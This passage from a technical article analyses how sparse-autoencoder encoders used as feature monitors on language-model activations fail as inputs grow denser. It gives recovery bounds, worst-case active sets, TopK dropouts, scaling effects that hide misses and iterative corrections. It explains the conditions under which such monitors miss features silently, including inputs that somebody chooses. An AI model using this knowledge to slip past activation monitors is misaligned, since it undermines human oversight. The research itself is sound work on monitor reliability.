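When $\ln k$ is much smaller than $\ln n$, the formula approaches $2k \ln n$, which Li and colleagues note is also the leading-order requirement for sparse decoders. So on typical active sets, a one-step encoder needs no higher power of $k$ than basis pursuit, but its limit is lower by a factor that depends on the problem's size and the threshold. In the running example, the limit falls from about 400 to between 46 and 70, a factor of between six and nine.

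Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same order for a given dictionary. In their Theorem 1, each feature is on independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1, so the average number active is $k = pn$. The encoder adds a bias to each reading and applies a ReLU. For unit-length directions, the bias is

$$b_i = -\frac12 - p \sum_{j \neq i} w_i \cdot w_j$$

The second term removes the average interference. Feature $i$ then comes out correctly if the interference stays within one half of its average. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, limits the chance that one feature breaks this rule, and adding up the chances covers all $n$ features. The encoder recovers the whole support with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if

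$$p \leq \frac{1}{\lVert W \rVert^2} \left( \frac{1}{8 \ln(2n/\varepsilon)} - \frac{\mu}{6} \right)$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the dictionary can stretch a code, and $\mu$ is the coherence. If the directions cover the space evenly, $\lVert W \rVert^2$ equals $n/d$. The guarantee then extends to an average $k$ of order $d/\ln n$, as long as $\mu$ is much smaller than $1/\ln n$.

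The running example does not meet the condition on $\mu$. For a 99% chance of success, the first term in the brackets is 0.0076. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.1, so the second term is 0.017 and the bound is negative. With the lowest coherence that the Welch–Rankin bound permits, about 0.015, the theorem would cover an average of 21 active features. These figures are low partly because Bernstein's inequality includes a separate term for the single largest overlap, which the Gaussian estimate omits.

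Vompa takes a different route to the same scaling. Fix a set of $k$ features and then draw the dictionary at random. Without noise, all $n$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the true strengths with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The active features can have any strengths between −1 and 1, as long as the strengths don't depend on the dictionary. For $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the leading constant is again 8. With $\delta$ at 1%, the bound covers 31 active features in the running example.

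A trained model's dictionary is fixed before the inputs arrive, so only part of the guarantee still holds, by an averaging argument. If every active set fails for at most 1% of dictionaries, then at least 90% of dictionaries fail on at most 10% of active sets. Ruling out those remaining failures requires adding up the failure chances of roughly $(n/k)^k$ sets, which adds a term of about $k \ln(n/k)$ to the logarithm. The required $d$ then grows as $k^2$.

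Vompa also tested how well a Gaussian estimate predicts failures. The simulations used randomly generated dictionaries with unit-length columns and switched on $k$ random features at strength 1, without noise. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each combination of $k$ from 2 to 24, four dictionary sizes from 512 to 4,096 and four widths from 64 to 512, and compared the largest reading errors with nine tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. The main comparison used dictionary entries with random signs, and further runs used Gaussian and Laplace entries.

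The results include only settings with at least 100 failures, which kept the sampling error near 10% and made 0.25% the lowest measurable failure rate. The predicted rate approached the measured one as failures became rare. This supports using the same kind of estimate for the running example, although the example's width is eight times the largest that Vompa simulated. The simulations do not test the assumption of random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

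### The most awkward active set

In a fixed dictionary, the overlaps within some sets of features add up instead of cancelling. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for how many active features an encoder can handle if it must succeed on every set. They again assume strengths of 0 or 1 and read each feature with its own direction, but they allow any bias.

Consider one feature $i$. When it is absent, the most harmful set contains the $k$ features with the largest positive overlaps, and the bias has to cancel their total. When it is present, the most harmful set contains the $k-1$ features with the largest negative overlaps, and the reading has to stay above zero after the bias. A suitable bias exists exactly when there is room between these two cases. Their Lemma 4 states this for unit-length directions as

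$$P_i(k) + N_i(k-1) < 1 \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

where $P_i(k)$ is the sum of the $k$ largest positive overlaps of feature $i$, and $N_i(k-1)$ is the sum of the sizes of its $k-1$ largest negative overlaps. If there are fewer overlaps of the right sign, the sum simply includes those that exist.

In the three-colour dictionary every overlap is −1/2. Since no overlaps are positive, the left side is 1/2 for two active colours and 1 for three. With a threshold between 0 and 1/2, the encoder can therefore handle any two colours, but it fails on three. In the pentagon, each direction has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81. The left side is 0.31 for one active feature and 1.43 for two, so no choice of biases handles every pair.

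Unlike the spark or the restricted isometry property, this condition is easy to check by computing the overlaps and sorting them for each feature. The argument also works when an SAE has separate encoder directions, with $v_i \cdot w_j$ replacing $w_i \cdot w_j$ and $v_i \cdot w_i$ replacing 1. An engineer could run that check on a trained SAE, but the result would describe interference between the SAE's own latents and might not apply to the model's true features.

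Ivanitskiy and colleagues then apply the lemma to two kinds of dictionary. The first is an equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs of directions have the same absolute overlap and that overlap is as small as the Welch–Rankin bound allows. Theorem 9 gives the exact limit when $n > d+1$:

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac12 \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{d(n-1)}{n-d}}\, \right\rceil \right\rfloor$$

The expression under the square root is $1/\mu^2$. The factor of one half comes from the signs of the overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that at least one feature has enough overlaps of each sign for both sums in Lemma 4 to reach their maximum. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the limit is close to $\sqrt d/2$.

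For the running example the formula gives 33. This assumes an idealised dictionary, because an equiangular tight frame of this size could exist only if $1/\mu$ were an odd integer, and here it is 66.1. The limit of 33 is not far below the 46 for typical sets, but the gap grows as models get wider. With four times the width and still 16 features per dimension, the formula would give 66, while the limit for typical sets would be about 164.

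Theorem 8 gives a guarantee of order $\sqrt{d/\ln n}$ for Gaussian dictionaries. It bounds a simpler quantity, which uses absolute overlaps and is at most about twice the true limit. In the running example, this quantity lies between 6 and 215 with at least 90% probability, so the true limit lies between 3 and 215.

If we estimate a typical feature's overlaps from the expected extremes of 65,535 normal variables, the eight largest positive overlaps add up to about 0.49 and the nine largest to about 0.54. Eight or nine badly placed features are therefore enough to push an absent feature's reading past one half, depending on the monitored feature's overlaps. Adjusting the bias doesn't help much, because the left side of Lemma 4 is about 0.91 for eight active features and 1.03 for nine.

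The chance that nine randomly chosen features are the worst nine is below one in $10^{37}$. The worst case matters if somebody can choose the input, but it can also matter for ordinary text in which related features occur together. Vompa gives the example of an overlap between "Christmas" and "December", which helps the encoder when both are present but misleads it on a text about Christmas in July. Twenty active features that each overlap the monitored one by 0.05 would add 1 to its reading. Interference from such a cluster grows in proportion to $k$, so an estimate of $\sqrt{k/d}$ is far too low.

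### Separate reading directions

An SAE learns its encoder separately from its decoder, so it doesn't have to read a feature along the direction in which the model stores it. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. The encoder can read each feature along a line perpendicular to the other's direction, so neither interferes with the reading of the other. For the same reason, an encoder can accurately read some dictionaries whose feature directions are almost parallel.

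With many more features than dimensions, the encoder cannot avoid all the others in this way. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are necessary if somebody can design both the feature directions and the reading directions, and every reading must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true strength for every $k$-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that

$$d = O_\varepsilon(k^2 \ln n) \quad \text{is enough, and} \quad d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\ln k} \ln \frac{n}{k}\right) \quad \text{is necessary}$$

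The symbols $O_\varepsilon$ and $\Omega_\varepsilon$ hide constant factors that depend on $\varepsilon$. Apart from logarithms, both bounds grow as $k^2$.

The upper bound uses random directions, whose overlaps are all below $\varepsilon/k$ once $d$ is large enough. Then $k$ active features add at most $\varepsilon$ to any reading.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the table of all products $v_i \cdot w_j$, which has the signals on its diagonal and the interference everywhere else. Since the vectors have $d$ coordinates, the rank of the table is at most $d$. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that a table with a diagonal near 1 and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, any group of $n/(4k+1)$ features must therefore contain a pair with interference above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem from graph theory then shows that some feature receives this much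 interference from at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these interference terms have the same sign, and switching on the features that cause them together shifts the reading by more than $\varepsilon$.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to encoders that add a bias and apply an increasing activation function, even if features can only be on or off. Such a function preserves the order of the readings, so if its output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, some threshold on the raw reading does too. The extended bound covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but does not directly cover TopK, where the cut-off for one latent depends on the readings of the others. Vompa suggests correcting the readings over several rounds as a remedy, and built an SAE that does this.

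The gap between linear and sparse decoding often comes with an example: a million features, 100 of them active, and a linear readout that needs 20,000 dimensions. That figure is exactly what the formula in the lower bound gives if the hidden constant is 1. However, the theorem also has a condition,

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\sqrt5\, k^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}$$

and for these numbers it requires $\varepsilon$ to be above 2.24. No useful encoder has such a large tolerance. An encoder that reports zero for every feature is never wrong by more than 1, because the strengths lie between −1 and 1.

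With a tolerance of one half, the condition would allow at most 36 active features among a million, and allowing 100 would require 20 million features. In the running example, it holds only up to 14 active features. Garg and colleagues regard the restriction as minor because they are mainly interested in $k$ of order $\ln n$, which is about 14 for a million features. Shi and colleagues include that limit on $k$ when they restate the theorem.

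The proof could not produce the figure of 20,000 anyway. It bounds the rank of a table with $n/(4k+1)$ rows, about 2,500 here, so it cannot show that more dimensions than that are necessary. The version with a bias and an activation function has a looser stated condition, $k < \sqrt n$, which the example meets, but its proof reuses the same step and appears to require more than 4 million features when $k$ is 100. The upper bound doesn't help either, because with the constants from its proof and a tolerance of one half, it comes to about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature.

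The example's figure of 20,000 dimensions is still a plausible, though unproven, guess at the worst-case requirement. If an equiangular tight frame with a million directions existed, the formula of Ivanitskiy and colleagues would require about 38,000 dimensions for 100 active features. That estimate assumes that the encoder reads each feature along its own direction, and separate reading directions might need fewer dimensions. For typical active sets, 20,000 is too high, because the Gaussian boundary $8k \ln n$ is about 11,000 dimensions with a threshold of one half, and less with a better threshold.

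### Reading error in trained toy models

These limits all assume fixed feature directions. A network that learns its own directions might arrange them to reduce interference, or it might not represent some features at all. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of toy network as Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,000 features in most experiments. The network reads each feature along that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. All features were equally important, and active ones had random strengths between 0 and 2.

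Narrow networks stored only some of the features and gave the rest directions of almost zero length, although every feature was equally common and equally important. As the width increased, the network stored more of them, until at a critical width it stored them all. If $\bar k$ is the average number of active features, the critical width grows as

$$d^* \sim \bar k \ln \frac{n}{\bar k}$$

This requirement has the same form as the one for basis pursuit, with a constant that depends on how much the feature strengths vary. It marks the point at which a network benefits from storing every feature, but some reading error remains well beyond that point.

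The average squared error per feature, $L$, grows differently on the two sides. With the strengths that Guo and colleagues used, their approximations are

$$L \approx \frac{4\bar k}{3n} \quad \text{well below } d^*, \qquad L \approx \frac{2\bar k^2}{3dn} \ln\frac{n}{\bar k} \quad \text{well above } d^*$$

Below the critical width, most of the error comes from features that the network has not stored. Each of these adds the same error whenever it is active, so the error is proportional to $\bar k$. Above the critical width, doubling $\bar k$ doubles both the number of active features and the variance of the interference on each reading, so the error grows roughly fourfold. The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be large enough to suppress nearly all the absent features and therefore also lowers the readings of the active ones. The errors in the trained networks followed both patterns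 closely.

Each of these measurements came from a network trained at the density in question, so they do not show what happens when a network trained on sparse inputs receives an unusually dense one. In Guo and colleagues' formula, cross-talk depends on the number of features active on the particular input. A dense input would therefore increase the cross-talk, while the bias would stay at the value that suited the average training input. For such an input, the miss and false-alarm estimates for a fixed threshold are a better guide than the training loss.

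Guo and colleagues also varied how often each feature was active. A common feature took up more of the available dimensions and received less cross-talk, and the network stored the rarest features last. Their explanation is quantitative only when the frequencies are fairly similar, and it assumes features activate independently. If language models follow the same pattern, a monitor for a rare feature would have noisier readings than $\sqrt{k/d}$ suggests, even on typical inputs.

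## How each encoder behaves as more features become active

We can compare encoders by switching on more and more features in one activation vector from the running example, each at strength 1, with the dictionary and each encoder held fixed. Every one-step encoder starts from the same readings, which scatter around 1 for present features and around 0 for absent ones. Their standard deviation around these values, $\sqrt{k/d}$, grows from 0.11 at 50 active features to 0.31 at 400. Encoders differ in the rule that turns these readings into a code, which determines whether a dense input mainly causes misses or false alarms.

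### ReLU and JumpReLU

A ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.5 and a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 both switch on every latent with a reading above 0.5. Positive interference causes their false alarms, and negative interference causes their misses. Because the threshold is fixed, both errors become more common as $k$ rises.

Most of the extra latents that activate on a dense input are false alarms, so L0 rises much faster than $k$, from about 145 at 100 active features to 970 at 200 and 3,950 at 400. A jump in L0 is a useful warning that an input is dense, but L0 then greatly overestimates the number of active features.

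JumpReLU outputs the full reading, while ReLU subtracts 0.5 from it. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, analysed the effect of such a subtraction in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, for a large number of equally common features. As in the networks of Guo and colleagues, the bias that suppresses absent features also distorts the values of present ones. Cowsik and colleagues trained one network with 512 features that multiplied each strength by about 1.29 and then subtracted about 0.18. Without interference, a feature at strength 0.5 would come out at 0.47, and any feature weaker than 0.14 would come out at zero.

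Cowsik and colleagues also show that when features are rare, replacing ReLU with another rule can reduce the reconstruction error by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors. This applies to any rule that treats each reading separately or filters some readings out, including JumpReLU and TopK. Such rules can reduce false alarms but cause more misses, and they cannot remove the interference.

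The bias can also be systematically wrong when density changes, because it partly serves to cancel the average interference, as in the formula of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, and that average depends on density. Suppose a latent's direction has an average overlap of 0.001 with the other features. At 100 active features, its reading is 0.1 too high on average, and a bias trained at that density subtracts the 0.1. At 400 active features, the excess is 0.4, so the same bias leaves 0.3. The remaining excess raises the latent's false-alarm rate at that density from about 5% to 26%.

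### TopK

Suppose a TopK encoder keeps $K = 100$ latents. If 50 features are active, the other 50 places go to the absent features with the most positive interference. Their readings are only about 0.35 to 0.47, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 ignores them. A monitor that treats any nonzero latent as a detection would raise 50 false alarms.

When more than 100 features are active, the encoder misses at least $k - K$ of them, even without interference. That is at least half of them with 200 active and three quarters with 400. It drops the features with the lowest readings, which are the weak ones and, among equally strong ones, those with the most negative interference. With 400 active, the estimated cut-off is about 1.22, so a feature at strength 1 stays in the code only if interference raises its reading by at least 0.22.

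The resulting code looks clean, since about 97 of its 100 latents are correct. L0 stays at 100 and gives no warning.

A TopK monitor also depends on how strong the other features are. If 100 other features are active at strength 2, a monitored feature at strength 1 will usually fall below the TopK cut-off. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it only about 5% of the time.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how easily latents fall out of a TopK code in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, and checked whether the latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They grouped the active latents by how far their scores were above the cut-off. In the group nearest the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. One latent, ranked last of the 128 active on the original text, fell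 to rank 155 on a paraphrase with the same meaning.

This experiment varied the wording, not the density, but it shows that a small shift in the readings can displace a latent. It also suggests that a larger budget alone doesn't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues raised $K$ from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent (one active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. A larger budget includes latents further down the ranking, where scores are closer together. The gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was below 0.01 on 10% of inputs at the smaller budget and 54% at the larger one. These figures come from activations averaged over all the tokens of a text, so they may not apply to a monitor that reads each token separately.

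Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty meant to keep a text's active latents ranked above the latents closest to displacing them when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5%. The rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on a Gemma model.

An engineer also cannot simply raise $K$ after training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that reconstruction improved slightly just above the training value, then became much worse as $K$ rose further. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to $K$. Training with $K$ and $4K$ at the same time fixed the problem but slightly reduced accuracy at $K$ itself.

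### BatchTopK

During training, BatchTopK sets one limit on the total number of feature activations across a batch. A deployed monitor cannot sensibly do this, because its reading of one person's message would depend on which other messages were in the batch.

At inference, BatchTopK replaces its batch budget with a fixed threshold. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) explains that training estimates this threshold from a moving average of activation statistics and the encoder applies it to every input. BatchTopK therefore fails in the same way as JumpReLU, except that all latents share one threshold. On a dense input, L0 can exceed $K$, and false alarms become more common. The BatchTopK encoder in the Rakuten system would behave this way if it follows the standard recipe.

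An ordinary TopK SAE can also run with a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues found that the fixed threshold reconstructed activations as well as TopK when it left fewer latents active on average than in training, but worse when it left more active.

### Scaling every input to the same length

Some SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates and then divide the vector by its length, so that every input has length 1. In the running example, $k$ features at strength 1 add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt k$, because their directions are nearly perpendicular. After scaling, a present feature reads about $1/\sqrt k$, and the standard deviation of the interference is

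$$\frac{\sqrt{k/d}}{\sqrt k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

which is 1/64 at every density. The signal-to-interference ratio is the same as before, but a fixed threshold now produces different errors. Absent features cross it equally often at any density, while present features sink towards it as $k$ grows.

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at half the usual reading. If the usual density is $k_0$, the typical reading reaches the threshold when

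$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k_0}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k = 4k_0$$

So at four times the usual density, the monitor misses the feature about half the time, and more often at higher densities. The next table compares this encoder with the other two. Both thresholds are set at half the reading for 100 active features, and TopK has a budget of 100. Each cell gives the chance of missing a present feature, followed by the number of absent features the encoder switches on.

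| Active features | Fixed threshold, unscaled input | Fixed threshold, scaled input | TopK, $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 0.001%; 0.2 | Under 0.001%; 45 | Under 0.001%; 50 |
| 100 | 0.07%; 45 | 0.07%; 45 | 1%; 1 |
| 200 | 1.2%; 770 | 9%; 45 | 50%; under 1 |
| 400 | 5.5%; 3,600 | 50%; 45 | 76%; 3 |

With scaled inputs, an engineer who watches only the false-alarm rate would notice nothing wrong. A single strong feature has the same effect as many weak ones. Adding one feature at strength 20 to a vector with 100 ordinary features increases the vector's length from 10 to about 22. The ordinary features' readings then fall from 0.1 to 0.045, below the threshold of 0.05.

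Scaling makes little difference to which latents a TopK encoder selects, because dividing all the readings by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A bias inside the encoder can change the order slightly. Scaling also shrinks the values of the selected latents. The SAEs of Gao and colleagues combine TopK with scaling, so a monitor with a threshold on one of their latents could miss a feature either because the encoder drops the latent or because it keeps the latent at a value below the threshold.

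The problem does not arise if an SAE multiplies all its inputs by the same constant, because a dense vector then stays longer than a sparse one. It is also absent from the synthetic experiments in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024), where the encoder receives the plain sum of features. Vompa trained SAEs on synthetic data with and without scaling. An engineer with only a scaled SAE can restore the behaviour in the unscaled column by multiplying each pre-activation by the vector's original length before applying the threshold.

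### Budgets that adapt to the input

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same number of latents for every token is probably not ideal. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can vary the number. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) describes the ability to adapt the number of active latents to the complexity of the input as a strength of ordinary SAEs. On dense inputs, however, most of the increase in active latents comes from interference. Stępień and colleagues similarly criticize BatchTopK because several high activations may reflect redundancy or noise instead of distinct concepts.

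Two recent designs keep the TopK rule but predict a budget for each input. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), Yao, Zhang and Du base the budget on the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini score passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density, and trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the last token. An S-shaped function then converts the predicted score into a budget of 20 to 320 latents. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72.

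Yao and colleagues compared this SAE with seven other designs on eight language models, using 16,384 latents each time. They report that it reconstructed activations best at equal sparsity. The main experiments used only the last token of each passage, whereas a monitor usually runs on every token. The complexity score also doesn't measure the number of active features, so a list of unrelated simple words could activate many features and still score low.

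SoftSAE (Stępień et al.) needs no complexity labels. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation and outputs a budget $K$ between zero and a fixed maximum. Ordinary TopK selection has no useful gradient with respect to $K$, so training starts with a smooth version that gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, and later switches to exact selection. A penalty discourages the average budget from exceeding a target, but an individual input can use much more. Stępień et al. report that SoftSAE balances reconstruction and interpretability better than fixed budgets do.

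Both budgets have a maximum, so a dense enough input will still force the encoder to drop active features. Even a perfect prediction of $k$ would solve only part of the problem, because the readings are too noisy to rank correctly. If the encoder in the running example always set $K$ equal to the true $k$, it would still miss an estimated 1% of active features at $k = 100$, 12% at 200 and 36% at 400, and it would select an equal number of absent features instead.

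### The amortisation gap

A one-step encoder is faster than a sparse solver because it applies one learned formula to every input, whereas the solver works out each code separately. Statisticians call this amortisation, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE always has this gap if it has more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once.

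The proof is simplest when strengths are nonnegative and there is no bias. Suppose an encoder with reading directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and a ReLU recovers every such code exactly. Let $A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of dot products $v_i \cdot w_j$.

1. Switch on feature 1 alone, at strength $f_1$. Latent 1 must output $f_1$, so $A_{11} = 1$. The same holds for every other feature, so all the diagonal entries are 1.
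2. Switch on features 1 and 2 together. Latent 1 now reads $f_1 + A_{12} f_2$, but must still output $f_1$. Therefore $A_{12} = 0$.
3. Repeat this for every pair. All the entries off the diagonal are zero, so $A$ is the identity table, which has rank $n$.
4. But the vectors have only $d$ coordinates, so the rank of $A$ is at most $d$, which is smaller than $n$. This is a contradiction.

O'Neill and colleagues note that the result also holds with biases. The same steps work for JumpReLU and TopK, because both leave a selected reading unchanged.

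The theorem is about recovering exact strengths, which a monitor may not need. In the three-colour dictionary, when two colours are active at strength 1, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each. This is an amortisation gap, but a suitable threshold still identifies both colours correctly. The theorem is also about recovering every possible sparse code, and it doesn't give the size of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older results in which a similar encoder recovers most codes from a random distribution. For a monitor, the miss and false-alarm estimates matter more than the existence of a gap. But the proof does show that more training cannot turn a one-step encoder into an exact solver.

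### Encoders that correct their first guess

An encoder can reduce interference by checking its first guess against the activation. Let $z$ be the current guess. The residual $h - Wz$ is the part of the activation that the guess fails to explain. Reading the residual along direction $w_i$ and adding the result to the current value of latent $i$ gives

$$z_i + w_i \cdot (h - Wz) = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)(f_j - z_j)$$

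In the correction pass, interference comes only from the errors $f_j - z_j$, rather than from the full strengths $f_j$ as in the first pass. With 100 active features and a budget of 100, a TopK first guess is nearly right, and one correction would reduce the standard deviation of the interference from 0.16 to about 0.03. With 400 active features and a budget of 400, more than a third of the first guess is wrong, and the same correction would reduce it only from 0.31 to about 0.27. These estimates are rough because they treat the errors as independent of the overlaps, but they suggest that correction helps most at intermediate densities, where the first guess is imperfect but mostly right.

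**FISTA** (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, solves the noisy version of basis pursuit. For nonnegative strengths, its basic step is

$$z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; z + \eta\, W^\top (h - Wz) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

The step moves each latent towards a better fit, subtracts a small penalty and sets negative values to zero. FISTA speeds this up with momentum, taking each step from a point slightly beyond the latest code in the direction of the last change. The first step from $z = 0$ is a ReLU encoder with bias $-\lambda$, scaled by the step size $\eta$, so a ReLU SAE resembles this algorithm stopped after one step. The step size has to be small when directions overlap. In the running example, a safe value is about 0.04, so FISTA needs many steps.

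**Matching pursuit** is a simpler version of orthogonal matching pursuit. It also picks one latent per round and subtracts its contribution, but it does not refit the earlier latents. In 2025, Costa and colleagues built an SAE around this procedure, the MP-SAE, and trained the dictionary through the successive rounds. Matching pursuit needs at least one round per active feature, so the ideal number of rounds depends on $k$, which the engineer does not know. A fixed number of rounds acts as a budget, as $K$ does.

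**IHT-SAE** is Vompa's own design, and its name refers to iterative hard thresholding. It takes the output of a TopK encoder as its first guess and then repeats

$$z \leftarrow \text{TopK}\big(z + \eta_t\, W^\top (h - Wz)\big)$$

followed by a ReLU. Training learns a separate step size $\eta_t$ for each round. The method updates all the latents together, so the number of rounds does not have to match the number of features. It still keeps at most $K$ latents, so an input with more than $K$ active features still loses some of them.

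All three methods take much more computation than a single encoder pass, which takes about 270 million multiplications per token in the running example. By Vompa's count, each IHT round takes about as much computation as a full pass through a TopK SAE's encoder and decoder, and a matching-pursuit round takes half as much. Each FISTA step needs the same two matrix products as an IHT round. Recovering 400 features by matching pursuit would take over 100 billion multiplications per token, about 13 times what Llama 3.1 8B needs. An engineer could avoid most of this work by computing all the overlaps between latents in advance, but the table would have 4.3 billion entries.

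O'Neill and colleagues measured the benefit on synthetic data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered feature strengths. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard SAE encoder. Starting from the SAE's code and optimising it separately for each input gave the highest score.

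When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest. It minimises the same objective as FISTA, but with ordinary gradient steps. Its advantage appeared with both three and nine active features, and was greatest where the codes are recoverable according to sparse-recovery theory. This is to be expected, since past that limit more computation can improve a solver's results only a little.

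O'Neill and colleagues repeated one of the comparisons with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, training both encoders on the true codes. The advantage of a hidden layer was slightly larger than in the small version. They attribute this to the larger number of dimensions. Another possible reason is that the larger problem is easier for a sparse decoder. By the rule of thumb $d = 2k\ln(n/k)$, it needs about 156 dimensions and has 200, while the small problem needs about 10 and has only eight.

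On GPT-2 activations, O'Neill and colleagues compared a standard SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and an iterative method with 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy of the model used the description to predict which examples would activate it. The median prediction score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. The iterative method also reconstructed activations slightly worse than the standard SAE. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the iterative method well.

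Vompa tested the correcting encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents for both. The table shows how much each model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, averaged over three training runs.

| Encoder | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.029 | 0.098 |
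| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half on both models. IHT did nearly as well on CLIP, but on Qwen3-4B four rounds made almost no difference and sixteen made the result worse. Vompa attributes this difference to a few very strong features that dominate the language model's activations. Matching pursuit removes these first, before they can distort the readings of weaker features. If that is right, matching pursuit would also suit a monitor that has to find a weak feature among strong ones, but the experiment measured reconstruction, not detection.

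Vompa also tested support recovery on synthetic data with 1,024 features, 128 dimensions and up to 49 features active at once, and reports that IHT-SAE can recover features beyond the limits of a linear reading. For each number of active features tested, the encoders had trained on inputs with anywhere from one active feature up to that number, so unlike a monitor facing an unusually dense input, they had already trained on inputs as dense as the test inputs.

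## What goes wrong when the dictionary is learned at the wrong density

An SAE learns its directions from unlabelled activations, and the number of features active at once affects whether it finds the right ones. The monitor can fail because the training activations are too dense, because the engineer chose an L0 that doesn't match them, or because it later receives inputs denser than any in training.

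### Training data that is too dense

When only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies along a single feature direction, so the directions show up as lines shared by many activations. When two are active, each activation lies in the plane spanned by two directions. When a hundred are active, each activation mixes a hundred directions and reveals little about any one of them.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with a ReLU encoder, no biases, and a decoder that is the transpose of the encoder. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, independently of the others. Theorem 2 covers the limit as $S$ approaches 1, where almost every nonzero activation contains just one feature. If no two feature directions have a positive overlap, that feature's latent equals its exact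 strength and ReLU sets all the others to zero, so the true dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, then by Theorem 3 no other dictionary does so, apart from reorderings. The proof gives the details only for two perpendicular features.

For less sparse data, Theorem 1 states that the true dictionary still minimises the loss if the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. But the right dictionary can give the wrong code. In their feature-shrinking example, three features share two dimensions:

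$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (0, 1), \quad w_3 = (0, -1)$$

When the three features have true strengths of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Its estimate for the second feature is a fifth of the true strength and its estimate for the third is zero, so the first feature appears to be the strongest when it is actually the weakest.

The reconstruction is perfect, so minimising the training loss won't change the SAE. A better decoder wouldn't help either, because (0.5, 0.2, 0) is a sparser code that produces the same activation. In a second example, which uses the three-colour directions, the encoder causes part of the error. It turns strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0), but the only code with at most two active colours that fits the activation is (0.4, 0.2, 0).

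Theorem 1 is correct for opposite pairs but not for triangles. When two of the three colours are active at strength 1, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Scaling up the encoder and decoder slightly would reduce that error while adding almost none on single-colour inputs. The true dictionary is therefore optimal at its original scale only if colours hardly ever occur together. The proof does not rule out this improvement because it shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero.

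The ban on positive overlaps is also very restrictive. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it, but the running example has $16d$. Even the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues violates it. So the theorems explain why sparsity helps, but they don't establish how sparse the data must be for a realistic dictionary.

Cui and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, well outside the theorems' conditions. As the features became sparser, fewer true features activated the same latent on average. For denser data, they propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to coordinates that many features share. This brought the codes closer to the features' true strengths on dense synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, the weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but they did not test whether the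 latents became better detectors.

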